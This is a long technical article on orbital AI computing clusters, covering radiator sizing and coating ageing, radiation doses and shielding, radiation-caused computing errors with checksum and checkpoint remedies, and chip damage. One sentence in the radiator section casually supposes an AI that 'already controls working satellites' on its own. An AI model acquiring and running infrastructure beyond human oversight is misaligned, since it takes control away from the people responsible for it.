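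How much the radiator's mass matters depends on the launch price. At $1,500 per kilogram, a radiator for the reference cluster would cost about $115 million to launch if it were built like the space station's. That is more than four times the $26 million that Forethought's model implies for the computing equipment. Turyshev's radiator would cost $15 million to launch at the same price per kilogram, and $1 million at $100 per kilogram.

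### How coatings age

A white radiator coating has to emit infrared and reflect sunlight. Its emissivity depends mostly on the bulk of the paint layer and changes little in space. Its reflectivity falls more, because ultraviolet light and charged particles create defects that darken the paint. Vapors from plastics and glues elsewhere on the satellite can also settle on the surface and turn brown in sunlight.

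Some white paints last much better in orbit than others. NASA's Long Duration Exposure Facility, a satellite covered in test materials, spent nearly six years in low Earth orbit before a space shuttle brought it back in 1990. Its samples of a white paint with a mineral binder had barely changed. A polyurethane paint had turned brown on the satellite's trailing side but stayed white on the leading side, where oxygen atoms from the upper atmosphere had eroded the darkened layer.

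Cavalier estimates that aging increases the radiator area a satellite needs by about 40 percent over five years. Loss of emissivity could hardly cause this alone, because emissivity would have to fall from 0.9 to 0.64. Even a drop to 0.85 would be unusual, and it would add only 6 percent.

Cavalier's figure of 40 percent more panel area is reasonable for a sunlit panel whose coating darkens badly with age, but far too high for a shaded one. A panel at 60 °C with one face toward the Sun would need 40 percent more area if the share of sunlight it absorbs rose from 9 to about 30 percent. At 20 °C, a rise to 20 percent would be enough, because a cooler panel radiates less heat. The same darkening on a panel that stays edge-on to the Sun adds only about 1 percent to the area needed.

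A satellite in orbit can't add radiator area. A sunlit panel that started at 60 °C and darkened that much would run at 77 °C under the same load, and keeping it at 60 °C would require the cluster to cut its power by 29 percent. Chip failures might make that cut unnecessary, since at 9 percent attrition a year, 38 percent of the accelerators would fail within five years and stop producing heat. This would help the working accelerators only if they shared a cooling loop with the failed ones.

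### Hot chips or large radiators

A radiator's heat emission rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a small increase in temperature greatly reduces the area needed. In Turyshev's example, raising the temperature from 77 to 112 °C cuts the ideal area by about a third. But hotter chips leak more current, run more slowly and wear out sooner.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* compares four designs. The coolest runs its GPUs at 2.6 gigahertz with radiators as large as its solar array, while the hottest runs them at 2.05 gigahertz with radiators 27 percent as large as its array. The cool design runs each chip 27 percent faster but needs nearly four times as much radiator. It becomes more attractive as launch gets cheaper, because the chips then make up more of the total cost.

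A heat pump could in principle let the radiator run hotter than the cluster by taking in heat at 50 °C and releasing it at 100 °C. At half the theoretical best efficiency, it would use 31 percent as much power as the cluster, and the radiator would have to shed that power as additional heat. The radiator would shrink by only about a quarter, and the cluster would depend on a compressor that nobody could repair. Forethought also concluded that heat pumps are probably not worth the trouble.

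Under the fourth-power law, a radiator of fixed size runs cooler when it has less heat to reject, so a cluster that has to last can run its chips at lower power. In Mugdho and colleagues' model of the A100, lowering the clock speed by 22 percent cuts power by about 41 percent. The same power cut across the whole reference cluster, with its 870 m² of edge-on panel, would cool the radiator from 60 to about 23 °C. The chips would cool even more, because the temperature difference between them and the radiator shrinks as less heat flows.

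### One large cooling system or many small ones

Dividing the cluster among many satellites shortens the distance that heat has to travel, but it does not reduce the total radiator area, since each kilowatt still needs as much panel. A 1-kilowatt accelerator needs less than a square meter of panel at 60 °C, and heat pipes or a vapor chamber can easily spread its heat that far. The coolest-running design in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* uses a vapor chamber in each small panel and no pumps.

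The choice is less clear for larger satellites. Van Berkel considers passive cooling plausible up to 100 kilowatts, but SpaceX, which has more experience than anyone with passively cooled satellites, chose liquid radiators and redundant pumping loops for the 120-kilowatt AI1. Small units can need pumps too. Bargatin and colleagues' design has at least one pump for every 2 kilowatts, or about 500 in a cluster of the reference size. A pump failure in that design would stop only one small computer, whereas a failure in a shared loop could stop hundreds of accelerators.

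### Physics, mass or upkeep

A solar-powered computer of any size can in principle stay cool enough in space if it spreads its heat out well enough. It can't release more heat than its solar array has absorbed, and a black plate near Earth that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides settles at about 58 °C, or 65 °C with Earth's infrared included, whatever its size. In practice, the radiators can be much smaller than the array. AI1's solar panels produce 250 watts per square meter, while its radiators reject more than 1,000.

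Radiator mass is an obstacle at today's launch prices. It would become a minor one if prices fell to $100 per kilogram and radiators could reject at least 100 watts per kilogram. Launch cost no longer matters for an AI that already controls working satellites.

Maintenance is the more lasting problem. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) estimates that a removable 5-kilowatt computing unit would overheat about one minute after losing its cooling. Software can cut the power in that time, but the unit stays off unless a second cooling loop takes over. With no one to make repairs, a leak, a puncture or a worn-out pump can disable a loop permanently.

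The safest design for a cluster meant to run for decades without repair would therefore be many small units with heat pipes, stable white coatings, edge-on panels and chips running well below full power. It would weigh more and compute less per chip than the satellites companies plan to launch.

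## Radiation beyond Earth and what shielding can do

The choice of orbit can change a satellite's radiation dose a hundredfold, though it makes little difference to cooling. Radiation in space consists mostly of fast protons and electrons. When they pass through a chip, they knock electrons loose from its atoms and deposit energy. The energy deposited over the years is the total ionizing dose, which gradually damages the chip. This dose is measured in rads, and one rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram. A single particle can also cause an error or destroy a component immediately, whatever the dose so far.

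How far a particle gets through a shield depends on its energy, given here in millions of electronvolts (MeV). A 10 MeV proton stops in less than 1 mm of aluminum, a 48 MeV proton in 10 mm, and a 1,000 MeV proton in about 1.5 m.

### Where the radiation comes from

Earth's magnetic field traps protons in the inner Van Allen belt and electrons in the outer one, which reaches past geostationary orbit. NASA's *The Radiation Environment for Electronic Devices on the GOES-R Series Satellites* (2006) gives energies of up to 10 MeV for the electrons and up to several hundred MeV for the protons. The inner belt comes closest to the ground over the South Atlantic because the magnetic field is slightly off-center. Satellites in low orbits get most of their exposure to trapped protons there.

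Solar particle events are bursts of particles, mostly protons, that follow eruptions on the Sun and last from hours to days. The particles' energies range from 0.1 MeV to about 10,000 MeV (Dalla, Herbst and colleagues, 2026, *Radiation doses during extreme solar energetic particle events*), but few events produce protons above 1,000 MeV.

Galactic cosmic rays arrive from outside the solar system at all times and from all directions. Most are protons, and the rest are mainly helium and heavier nuclei up to iron. Galactic cosmic rays are sparse, but some have energies of millions of MeV.

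The Sun's activity rises and falls over about 11 years. Solar particle events are most common in the active years, while cosmic rays are somewhat weaker then because the solar wind's magnetic field deflects more of them. *Long-term performance of SiPMs in space environment* (2026) notes that low orbits also have fewer trapped protons when the Sun is most active. Extra ultraviolet light heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and absorbs some of the protons. A cluster that runs for decades will go through the whole cycle several times.

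### Yearly doses

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip in Google's planned orbit would receive about 150 rad a year behind 10 mm of aluminum. Bargatin and colleagues, who propose hanging computers along a cable at 1,600 km, calculate about 1,000 rad a year behind 20 mm of water and aluminum. Turyshev gives approximate five-year doses for several other orbits, shown in the table as yearly averages.

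| Orbit | Shield | Rad per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 km, medium tilt | A few mm of aluminum | 600–1,200 | Turyshev |
| 600 km, dawn-dusk | 3.5 mm of aluminum | 1,000 | Turyshev |
| 650 km, dawn-dusk | 10 mm of aluminum | 150 | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
| 1,200 km, steep tilt | A few mm of aluminum | 2,400–4,000 | Turyshev |
| 1,600 km, dawn-dusk | 20 mm of water and aluminum | 1,000 | Bargatin and colleagues |
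| Geostationary | 5 mm of aluminum | 4,000 | Turyshev |

Bargatin and colleagues' dose is nearly seven times Google's, although their shield is at least as good, because their orbit is higher. Twenty millimeters of water alone would stop protons of up to about 47 MeV, almost the same as 10 mm of aluminum, and any aluminum in the mix would stop more. At 650 km a satellite meets the inner belt only over the South Atlantic, but at 1,600 km it passes through the belt's lower part on every orbit, where many protons have more than enough energy to cross the shield. The team accepted the higher dose because a dawn-dusk orbit at about 1,600 km stays out of the Earth's shadow all year.

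The radiation dose also depends on the orbit's tilt. At 500 km, a satellite that stays above the equator receives at most 10 rad a year, while one on an orbit tilted by 51 degrees receives about 200, according to *Mission Radiation Environment Modeling and Analysis* (Alena, 2022). The tilted orbit crosses the South Atlantic region on nine of its 15 daily circuits. A low equatorial orbit would therefore protect the chips best, but the satellite would need large batteries for its regular passes through the Earth's shadow.

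Interplanetary space has no radiation belts, so the dose depends on the Sun. On the way to Mars, the radiation detector on NASA's Curiosity rover measured cosmic rays inside the spacecraft at levels corresponding to 10 to 20 rad a year. One bad solar storm can deliver more than that in a day. Google equates one rad to about 8 million protons per square centimeter, so a billion protons per square centimeter reaching the chip would add roughly 130 rad. The storms of October 1989 sent particles on about that scale.

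How thick a shield a deep-space machine needs depends on solar storms. *HEP-like 1550 nm wide-field pixelated optical receiver for inter-satellite laser links* (2026) calculates the shielding for the light detector in a laser link, a part that a computing cluster spread over several spacecraft would also need. On a two-year mission, the detector needs about 15 mm of aluminum for 90 to 95 percent confidence that it will survive the solar particles, and at least 26 mm for 99 percent confidence.

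A spacecraft leaving Earth may also collect a large dose in the radiation belts, especially if it uses electric thrusters, which take months to raise an orbit. *The START mission* (2026) describes a small spacecraft that would climb this way to observe the asteroid Apophis in 2029. Its designers set a limit of 80,000 rad for its commercial electronics. They found that 2.2 mm of aluminum shielding would not keep the dose below that limit, so they chose at least 3 mm.

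These orbital doses all come from models. NASA put the uncertainty of its long-term averages at a factor of two for trapped protons and two to five for trapped electrons, with daily values that can vary a hundredfold or more. Where Google estimates 150 rad, the actual dose could plausibly be 75 or 300 rad.

### Why the first millimeters help most

A dose-depth curve plots the dose inside a shield against the shield's thickness. The curve falls steeply at first because a thin layer stops the low-energy particles, which are by far the most numerous. It then flattens because the remaining particles have more energy, so each further millimeter stops a smaller share of them.

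*Low Thrust Electric Propulsion Mission Concepts For a 3-Meter Class Space Telescope* (2026) breaks down the dose from a single trip out through the belts by type of radiation:

| Radiation | Rad behind 5 mm of aluminum | Rad behind 10 mm of aluminum | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons | 111 | 0.18 | 99.8% |
| X-rays from stopped electrons | 10.2 | 6.4 | 38% |
| Protons | 37.4 | 12.4 | 67% |
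| Total | 158.6 | 19.0 | 88% |

The second 5 mm removes almost all the electrons, but stopping electrons produces X-rays, which pass through aluminum much more easily. Behind 10 mm, nearly all the remaining dose comes from X-rays and energetic protons, and another 10 mm would reduce it far more slowly. A second model of the belts gives 73 and 31 rad for the same trip because it has fewer electrons and more protons.

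The best thickness therefore depends on the orbit. In geostationary orbit, most of the dose behind a few millimeters of shielding comes from electrons, so going from 5 to 10 mm should reduce that dose sharply. At 1,600 km, where energetic protons do most of the damage, the extra 5 mm helps less. Near 600 km, thicker shielding is still worthwhile. Turyshev's figure of 1,000 rad behind 3.5 mm and Google's figure of 150 rad behind 10 mm suggest that the additional 6.5 mm removes about 85 percent of the dose.

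Shielding does little against cosmic rays. *Radiation Total Dose for PRIMA* (2026) simulates the shielding of a proposed infrared telescope 1.5 million km from Earth, whose aluminum structure ranges in thickness from a few millimeters to more than 200 mm. The structure blocks most protons below about 100 MeV, but protons with much higher energies pass through with almost all their energy. Solar protons still do about 48 times as much damage by displacing atoms as galactic protons do, because there are so many more of them.

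A very energetic particle can also hit an atomic nucleus in the shield and break it apart. The fragments, called secondary particles, include neutrons and more protons, and can reach the chip. About one proton in 40 has such a collision in 10 mm of aluminum, but more than one in five does in 100 mm. A shield that thick can stop one particle and send several others onward. The Earth's atmosphere also produces secondary particles. Radiation in the atmosphere peaks about 20 km up, where these particles are most plentiful, and falls off below that. The atmosphere has a mass of about 10 metric tons above each square meter of ground, equivalent to nearly 4 m of aluminum.

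Thick walls lower the total radiation dose substantially but hardly reduce the number of errors that cosmic rays cause. NASA engineers wrote in 2006 that shielding is not an effective defense against single-event effects and recommended choosing parts that resist them.

### Aluminum, plastic, water and rock

Protons lose energy mainly to the electrons in a shield. Hydrogen has about twice as many electrons per kilogram as other light elements, so a shield made of hydrogen-rich material can be lighter and still stop the same protons. The table shows how much of each material it takes to stop a 100 MeV proton.

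| Material | Mass per square meter | Thickness |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminum | 100 kg | 37 mm |
| Solid rock | 95 kg | 34 mm |
| Loose soil from the Moon or an asteroid | 95 kg | 55 mm |
| Water | 77 kg | 77 mm |
| Polyethylene | 73 kg | 77 mm |

Polyethylene, the plastic in shopping bags, thus saves about a quarter of the mass. Its advantage is larger against cosmic rays. A hydrogen nucleus is a single proton and can't break into fragments, so the plastic creates fewer secondary neutrons for its mass. But polyethylene conducts heat poorly, softens at around 100 °C, and can't support the spacecraft the way an aluminum wall can, so a designer would probably put it inside a thinner metal box.

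Water works almost as well and can also carry heat, as in Bargatin and colleagues' design. But if the water leaks, the computer loses part of its shield along with its cooling. Propellant can also serve as shielding, but the spacecraft gradually uses it up.

Rock shields slightly better than aluminum per kilogram, but its main advantage is that it doesn't have to be launched. Three or four meters of solid rock would put as much mass overhead as Earth's atmosphere does and stop most cosmic rays and their fragments. A machine would have to dig up, move and pile the rock, or settle into an existing hole. On the Moon, the ground also blocks radiation from half the sky.

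### The mass of the box

A square meter of aluminum 10 mm thick has a mass of 27 kg. The reference cluster would need 14 of Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy racks. Each takes up about 0.5 m³, so together they would fill about 7 m³.

A single cube of that volume has 22 m² of surface, and its shield would weigh about 600 kg. Splitting the cluster among eight satellites the size of SpaceX's AI1 doubles the surface and brings the shielding to 1,200 kg. Splitting it into 500 2-kilowatt computers would bring the shielding to about 4,700 kg. Small independent units make cooling more robust, but they need roughly eight times as much shielding as one large box.

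Even 4.7 tons of shielding is less than half the mass of the radiator in Turyshev's estimate. Launching it would cost $7 million at $1,500 per kilogram, and less than $500,000 at $100 per kilogram. Shielding against trapped and solar particles is affordable for any of these designs.

Bargatin and colleagues' mass budget is too small for the shield they describe, though. Each of their 2-kilowatt computers weighs about 10 kg, including 5 kg of radiator and 2 kg of solar panels. If the remaining 3 kg were all water in a layer 20 mm thick, it would cover a cube only 16 cm on a side and leave no mass for the chips. To keep the dose to 1,000 rad a year, their design would need heavier computers or a shield that covers only the most sensitive parts. Designers often concentrate shielding this way. START's designers, for example, put extra shielding around the flight computer, power electronics and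 memory.

Shielding mass rises steeply if the shield has to stop cosmic rays. A wall 100 mm thick around the single cube would weigh 6.6 tons. Stopping a 1,000 MeV proton takes 1.5 m of aluminum, which would weigh about 300 tons, and many cosmic rays have more energy than that.

### A severe solar storm

The strongest solar radiation storm since October 2003 reached Earth on 19 January 2026, according to *Earth was just hit by the strongest solar radiation storm* (Dobrijevic, 2026). The US weather agency NOAA rated it S4, the second-highest level on its scale. The Russian Academy of Sciences' solar astronomy laboratory reported a peak of 37,000 proton flux units (*Рекордный радиационный шторм ударил по Земле*, 2026). One unit is one proton above 10 MeV per second per square centimeter per steradian of sky. The highest value since 1976 was 43,000, in March 1991.

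At that peak, about 465,000 protons crossed each square centimeter every second, counting all directions. Most had little energy by the standards of such storms, and detectors on the ground registered nothing. As an illustration, if the peak had lasted a full day and 1 percent of the protons had crossed 10 mm of aluminum, a chip behind that shield and outside the Earth's magnetic field would have received about 50 rad by Google's conversion. That is as much as it would receive in four months in Google's planned orbit. The true figure could be a few times higher, because protons slowed by the shield deposit more energy in the chip. Satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit would receive perhaps a third as much, since storm particles reach them mainly near the poles.

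The storm of 11 November 2025 had fewer protons but more energetic ones. It caused the largest rise in ground-level radiation in almost 20 years, and scientists measured it with instruments on weather balloons and aircraft (Lee, 2026, *Last Year’s Monster Solar Storm Gave a Transatlantic Flight a 43% Radiation Boost*). One transatlantic flight received 43 percent more radiation than normal. A metal box protects chips much less from this kind of storm, so the peak number of protons alone is a poor guide to the danger.

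Tree rings and ice cores contain traces of far larger storms. For the one in 775, Dalla and colleagues' estimates imply a radiation dose to people in deep space of roughly 8 to 75 sieverts, even behind the equivalent of 11 cm of aluminum. The dose in silicon would be about 400 to 4,000 rad. A storm in September 2017 produced 0.008 sieverts behind the same thickness. The estimate for 775 assumes that a single storm left the whole trace and that its particles had the same mix of energies as in a well-measured 1956 storm. Such events happen about once every few thousand years. If the average interval is 2,000 years, a cluster that runs for 20 years has a 1 percent chance of being exposed to one.

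## Computing errors caused by radiation and how software copes with them

The most energetic particles reach even well-shielded chips, and a single one can corrupt a calculation. Apart from latch-up and other destructive strikes, these faults last only until software rewrites the wrong value or restarts the program, so the lack of technicians matters less than it does for broken parts. However, many of these errors go unnoticed.

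### How a particle changes a bit

An on-chip memory cell is a circuit that holds one of two voltages, standing for 0 or 1. A charged particle passing through silicon frees one electron for about every 3.6 electronvolts of energy it deposits. If the cell's transistors collect enough of this charge, the cell switches to the opposite value. In a modern chip, that takes roughly a femtocoulomb (about 6,000 electrons) or less. In arithmetic circuits, the same charge can cause a brief voltage pulse, and the chip may then store a wrong result.

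A 50 MeV proton frees only about 600 electrons per micrometer of silicon, so nearly all protons pass through without effect. Most of those that do have an effect hit a silicon nucleus, and the recoiling fragments free far more charge within a few micrometers. Heavy cosmic rays can have an effect without such a collision because they free many more electrons along their path. An iron nucleus has 26 times the charge of a proton, and at the same speed it frees 26², or 676, times as many electrons per micrometer.

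The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. AI accelerators often use a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. If a particle flips the lowest fraction bit of the number 0.5, the result is 0.504, which hardly matters to a neural network. If it flips the highest exponent bit, the result is about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

A flipped bit can have four outcomes that matter to an operator:

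- In a corrected error, the hardware notices the flip and repairs it, and the program continues.
- In a detected but uncorrectable error, the hardware knows that the data are wrong but can't restore them, so the program usually has to stop.
- In silent data corruption, the program continues with a wrong value and nothing reports a fault.
- In a crash, the particle upsets a control circuit and the chip or its host processor stops responding until it restarts.

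### Google's proton test

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a Trillium TPU and its AMD host server in a beam of 67 MeV protons at the University of California, Davis. The 8 cm wide beam covered the processor and the HBM stacks beside it. The TPU kept its heat sinks so it could run at full power. Because the main heat sink would have blocked the beam, the team aimed at the chip from below, through 1 mm of aluminum chassis, a smaller heat sink and the circuit board. The protons therefore arrived with a range of energies below 67 MeV.

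The beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rad a minute. Even at the lowest setting, the chip received in one minute what it would get in about five days in Google's planned orbit. During the exposure, the chip ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The memory tests logged each error and continued, while the other programs stopped at the first significant error so the team could measure how much radiation it took to cause one.

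The table converts the results to Google's estimated dose of 150 rad a year. The host processor figures are based on one host for every two accelerators, as in Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy rack.

| Event | Dose per event | One device | Reference cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 14.4–20 rad | Every 35–49 days | 21–29 a day |
| Uncorrectable HBM error | 44 rad | Every 107 days | 9 a day |
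| Host crash from a memory fault | 400 rad | Every 2.7 years | One every 2 days |
| Host crash from a processor fault | 450 rad | Every 3 years | One every 2 days |
| Accelerator crash | 5,000 rad | Every 33 years | One every 12 days |

At the team's typical figure of 17 rad per event, the cluster has 24 silent errors a day, more than 2.5 times the number of uncorrectable memory errors. An operator who counted only hardware-reported errors would therefore miss most of them. The hosts crash about 12 times as often as the accelerators, even though there are half as many hosts. Replacing the host processors with more radiation-resistant ones would prevent most of the crashes without slowing the AI model's arithmetic.

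The team could not count corrected HBM errors because the memory's firmware reports them only above a threshold set by the manufacturer. This would also be a problem in orbit, because a rising number of corrected errors can be an early sign that a memory stack is wearing out, and the operator would not see the increase until the count was already high.

The HBM error rate is based on 203 errors, so its statistical uncertainty is about 7 percent. The accelerator crash rate is less certain because it is probably based on only a few events. Even the chip that received the highest dose, 15,000 rad, would have crashed only about three times at that rate. The dose in orbit is uncertain by a factor of about two, which alone means there could be anywhere from 12 to 48 silent errors a day. The beam also contained no heavy ions, so the test provides little evidence about errors from heavy cosmic rays,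 which matter most in deep space.

Error rates would be much higher during a severe solar storm. If a storm delivered 17 rad to the chips in one day, the cluster would have about 1,000 silent errors and nearly 400 uncorrectable memory errors that day. An operator might suspend training until the storm passed and use the cluster only for short tasks it can repeat.

### Errors in blocks

Engineers who can't get time at a particle accelerator simulate radiation by changing values in a running program, a method called fault injection. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) explains that accelerator tests are more realistic but reveal little about how an error spreads inside a chip, because engineers can observe only a few of its signals. It adds that fault injection lets engineers follow each step, but the results depend on the simulated faults resembling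 real ones.

Many simulations of radiation errors flip one bit at a time. To test whether this is realistic, Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, exposed TPUs to neutrons, protons and heavy ions. The total exposure equaled more than 1,000 years of a space mission. They found that a fault typically corrupts a rectangular block of the output rather than a single number. This is probably because a TPU multiplies matrices by passing numbers from cell to cell through a grid of multipliers, so one faulty cell can affect many results.

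Coelho and colleagues then built a fault injector that reproduces these blocks. It predicted the TPUs' failure rates to within a factor of 1.7 on average, which is no worse than the uncertainty in the orbital dose. In 6 million simulated faults, fully connected and convolutional layers were the most vulnerable parts of the networks. How an error spread also depended on the input, especially in models that use attention, as language models do. A test with only a few prompts could therefore give a misleading error rate.

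Fault-aware training exposes a network to simulated faults so that it learns to give the right answer despite them. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) describes a version that flips scattered single bits. It leaves out cases where one particle flips several bits, and it assumes that the hardware protects the control circuits. A network trained this way may cope less well with the block pattern that appears under a real beam.

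### Error-correcting memory

An error-correcting code stores extra bits alongside the data. Each extra bit records whether one group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The groups overlap so that every data bit belongs to a different combination of them. When a bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it, and the hardware flips it back. For 64 bits of data, seven check bits are enough to locate any single flip, and an eighth lets the hardware detect that two bits have flipped, though not which two. These eight check bits increase the number of memory cells needed by 12.5 percent.

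Two particles can defeat the code by flipping two bits in the same group at different times. To prevent this, the hardware periodically reads the whole memory and repairs single flips before a second one occurs, a process called scrubbing. Scrubbing doesn't help when one particle flips several neighboring bits at once or disrupts the memory's control circuits, so some uncorrectable errors remain.

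An error-correcting code protects stored data but can't detect a multiplier's mistakes. If the chip calculates 59 when the correct result is 43, the memory will store 59 without detecting an error. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found wrong results even when the HBM had reported no uncorrectable error, and they concluded that most silent errors arise in the processor's logic and on-chip memory.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

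There is a cheap way to check a matrix multiplication. Take this product:

| First matrix | Second matrix | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1  2 | 5  6 | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | 7  8 | 43  50 |

The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying this pair by the second matrix gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. These must equal the column sums of the product, and they do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. Similarly, the rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying the first matrix by this pair gives 41 and 93, the row sums of the product.

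Suppose a particle turns the 43 into 59. The first column adds up to 78 instead of 62, and the second row to 109 instead of 93. Both sums are too large by 16, so the error must be where that column and row cross, and subtracting 16 restores the correct value.

Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows each takes *n*³ multiplications, and the two checks take 2*n*². For two-by-two matrices, the checks therefore take as many multiplications as the product itself, but at *n* = 4,096 they add only 0.05 percent. The actual overhead is higher because the chip also has to read the matrices again to add up their rows and columns, but this is still far less extra work than doing everything twice.

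The block-shaped errors that Coelho's team found are harder to correct. When several numbers in a block are wrong, the chip can use the sums to detect the error but may not be able to work out the right values. It can then repeat the multiplication, which adds little work because each accelerator makes such an error only about once in 41 days.

Checksums have two other weaknesses. Computers round the results of most calculations, so the check has to tolerate small differences between the sums. It therefore misses errors about the same size as the rounding, though these are also the least harmful. The check also covers only matrix multiplication. It misses errors that enter during other steps or before the chip has calculated the checksums.

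### Running everything two or three times

Two accelerators can run the same calculation and compare results. If the results differ, a third run shows which was right. At Google's rate, a one-second calculation goes wrong silently about once in 3.6 million runs, so both copies would go wrong together only about once in 13 trillion. Triple modular redundancy avoids the delay of a third run by running all three copies from the start.

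Running every computation twice cuts the reference cluster's useful output to that of 500 accelerators, and running it three times, to that of 333. That is a large loss for catching 24 errors a day. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* also notes that redundant processors and software countermeasures reduce the computing done per unit of energy. In orbit, the same output then requires more solar panel and radiator area. Duplication makes more sense for a few critical jobs, such as the flight computer's commands to the thrusters.

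Data centers on the ground already use related techniques. Semiconductor Engineering's *Google Details Five Generations Of TPU Training Supercomputers* (2026) lists built-in self-test and hardware replay among the features that keep Google's machines running. A self-test finds permanently faulty circuits, but it misses a temporary error from an earlier particle strike because the circuit is working correctly again by the time of the test. Replay, which generally means repeating an operation, can catch such an error if the chip compares the two results.

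### Saving progress

A training run on many accelerators normally has to stop when one of them reports an uncorrectable error. To avoid starting again from the beginning, software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and everything else needed to resume. If saving takes *C* minutes, the software saves every *τ* minutes, and the run halts every *M* minutes on average, the fraction of time lost is

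C/τ + τ/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost in halts, each of which wipes out half an interval on average. Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second, and the total is smallest when

τ = √(2CM)

The reference cluster has about nine uncorrectable memory errors and one host crash a day, so it halts about every 144 minutes. If saving its progress takes one minute, the best interval between saves is 17 minutes, and the cluster loses about 12 percent of its time. If each restart takes another five minutes, the loss rises to about 15 percent.

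Many of the halts would come during passes over the South Atlantic, so software could reduce the loss somewhat by saving a checkpoint just before each pass and saving less often elsewhere.

Larger clusters need faster checkpoints. With 100,000 accelerators, the run would halt every 86 seconds, and if each checkpoint took a minute, it would make almost no progress. If saving took one second, the loss would fall back to about 15 percent, but restarts would have to be just as quick. To achieve this, each accelerator could keep a copy of its neighbor's data in memory, so that only the failed part has to reload.

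Checkpoints don't protect against silent errors, because the software saves the corrupted values along with the good ones. An operator who discovers the damage later has to go back to a checkpoint from before the error, which requires keeping old checkpoints and knowing when the error occurred.

### Why training is more sensitive than inference

Inference doesn't change the model's parameters, so a silent error usually affects only one response. The user may not notice the error, because a slightly wrong number deep inside the network often doesn't change the words the model chooses.

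The exception is an error that stays in memory. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a much smaller accelerator that was sorting images into categories. During a total exposure of 43 billion protons per square centimeter, it twice returned a wrong category while the system appeared to run normally. All nine faults in the test began under a 4 cm beam that also hit the memory and other parts of the circuit board. None began under a 2 cm beam centered on the main chip, so protecting that chip alone would not have been enough.

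Memon and colleagues recommend checking the content of the final results and using recovery procedures that reach every place where corrupted data can persist. For a language model, the most important place is the memory that holds its parameters, because a corrupted parameter would affect every response until the model was reloaded. A Trillium TPU can read all 32 gigabytes of its HBM in about a fiftieth of a second, so software could check the parameters against a stored checksum every few minutes and reload them from a solid-state drive if they had changed.

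Long tasks are more exposed to silent errors than short ones. A model running on eight accelerators has a silent error about every five days. In a task that lasts several weeks, an error can end up in the model's notes, and later steps may build on it. The model could still find the error by rereading its work, as it might catch its own mistakes.

Each training step updates the parameters that the next step starts from. The reference cluster has a 37 percent chance of completing one hour without a silent error, and would have about 700 such errors in a month. If each step takes ten seconds, roughly one step in 360 contains an error.

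Most of these errors may do little harm. In a common form of training, each accelerator processes its own share of the data, and the cluster averages the results. Averaging across 1,000 accelerators shrinks an error of 0.004 on one of them to 0.000004, well below the random variation that training tolerates. An error of 10³⁸ is still enormous after averaging, but software can easily detect it and discard the step. The dangerous errors are large enough to push the parameters in a wrong direction but small enough to be mistaken for normal variation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did not measure how often these occur.

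### Working around dead accelerators

Software also has to handle accelerators that fail permanently. Google groups the chips of Ironwood, a newer TPU than Trillium, into cubes of 64, and 144 cubes form one large machine. According to Google Cloud, a whole cube counts as unhealthy if one chip or link in it fails, although customers can still use the rest of the cube for other work. Google plans for large training runs to use 130 healthy cubes, which leaves 14 spare.

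This works because technicians keep repairing the cubes. If 9 percent of chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, the 14 spare cubes would be used up in about six days. After a year, fewer than one cube in 400 would still have all its chips working, even though 91 percent of the chips would still work.

A cluster that cannot be repaired needs a network and software that can use any set of working accelerators, wherever the failed ones are. Inference can run on small groups, because a model that fits on eight accelerators needs only eight good ones with working links. Large training runs are harder to rearrange because they rely on fast connections in a regular pattern.

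### Measurements from orbit

Google's Suncatcher prototype could show whether the beam results hold in space. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) called the satellite's haiku the first AI response from a data-center TPU in orbit, but a haiku can read well even if some of the numbers used to generate it were wrong. Techno-Science's *Google sent its AI chips into orbit* (2026) noted in October that Google had not yet published performance figures, and The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) reported that the radiation tests were still to come.

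The satellite will probably record few errors. Google hopes to operate it for a year, according to WXXI News. With one 20-minute session per orbit, its TPUs would absorb only about 30 rad while running. At the rate from the beam test, that would cause about two silent errors, with a 17 percent chance of none. The number may be higher because the satellite flies at 800 km, above the 650 km orbit for which Google estimated the dose. Google could record more errors by running the TPUs during passes over the South Atlantic, using calculations whose correct answers it already knows.

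## Permanent radiation damage, and what hardened chips cost in performance

Restarting a chip clears a flipped bit, but radiation also causes damage that a restart can't undo. Some of it builds up over years as the total dose rises. Single particles cause the rest, by short-circuiting a chip or burning out a transistor in its power supply.

### Trapped charge and displaced atoms

A thin insulating layer separates a transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the current, from the silicon that carries it. Radiation frees electrons in this layer. The electrons escape almost at once, but the positive charges they leave behind move slowly, and some get trapped near the silicon. The trapped charge acts like a small voltage that is always on, so the transistor may leak current when it should be off.

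The largest voltage shift that a dose *D* can cause is

ΔV = qgDd²/ε

Here *d* is the insulator's thickness, *q* is the charge of an electron, and ε is the insulator's permittivity. The factor *g* is the number of electrons that one rad frees per unit of volume, about 8 trillion per cubic centimeter in silicon dioxide. Thickness enters twice because a thicker layer collects more charge and each charge has more effect the farther it is from the gate.

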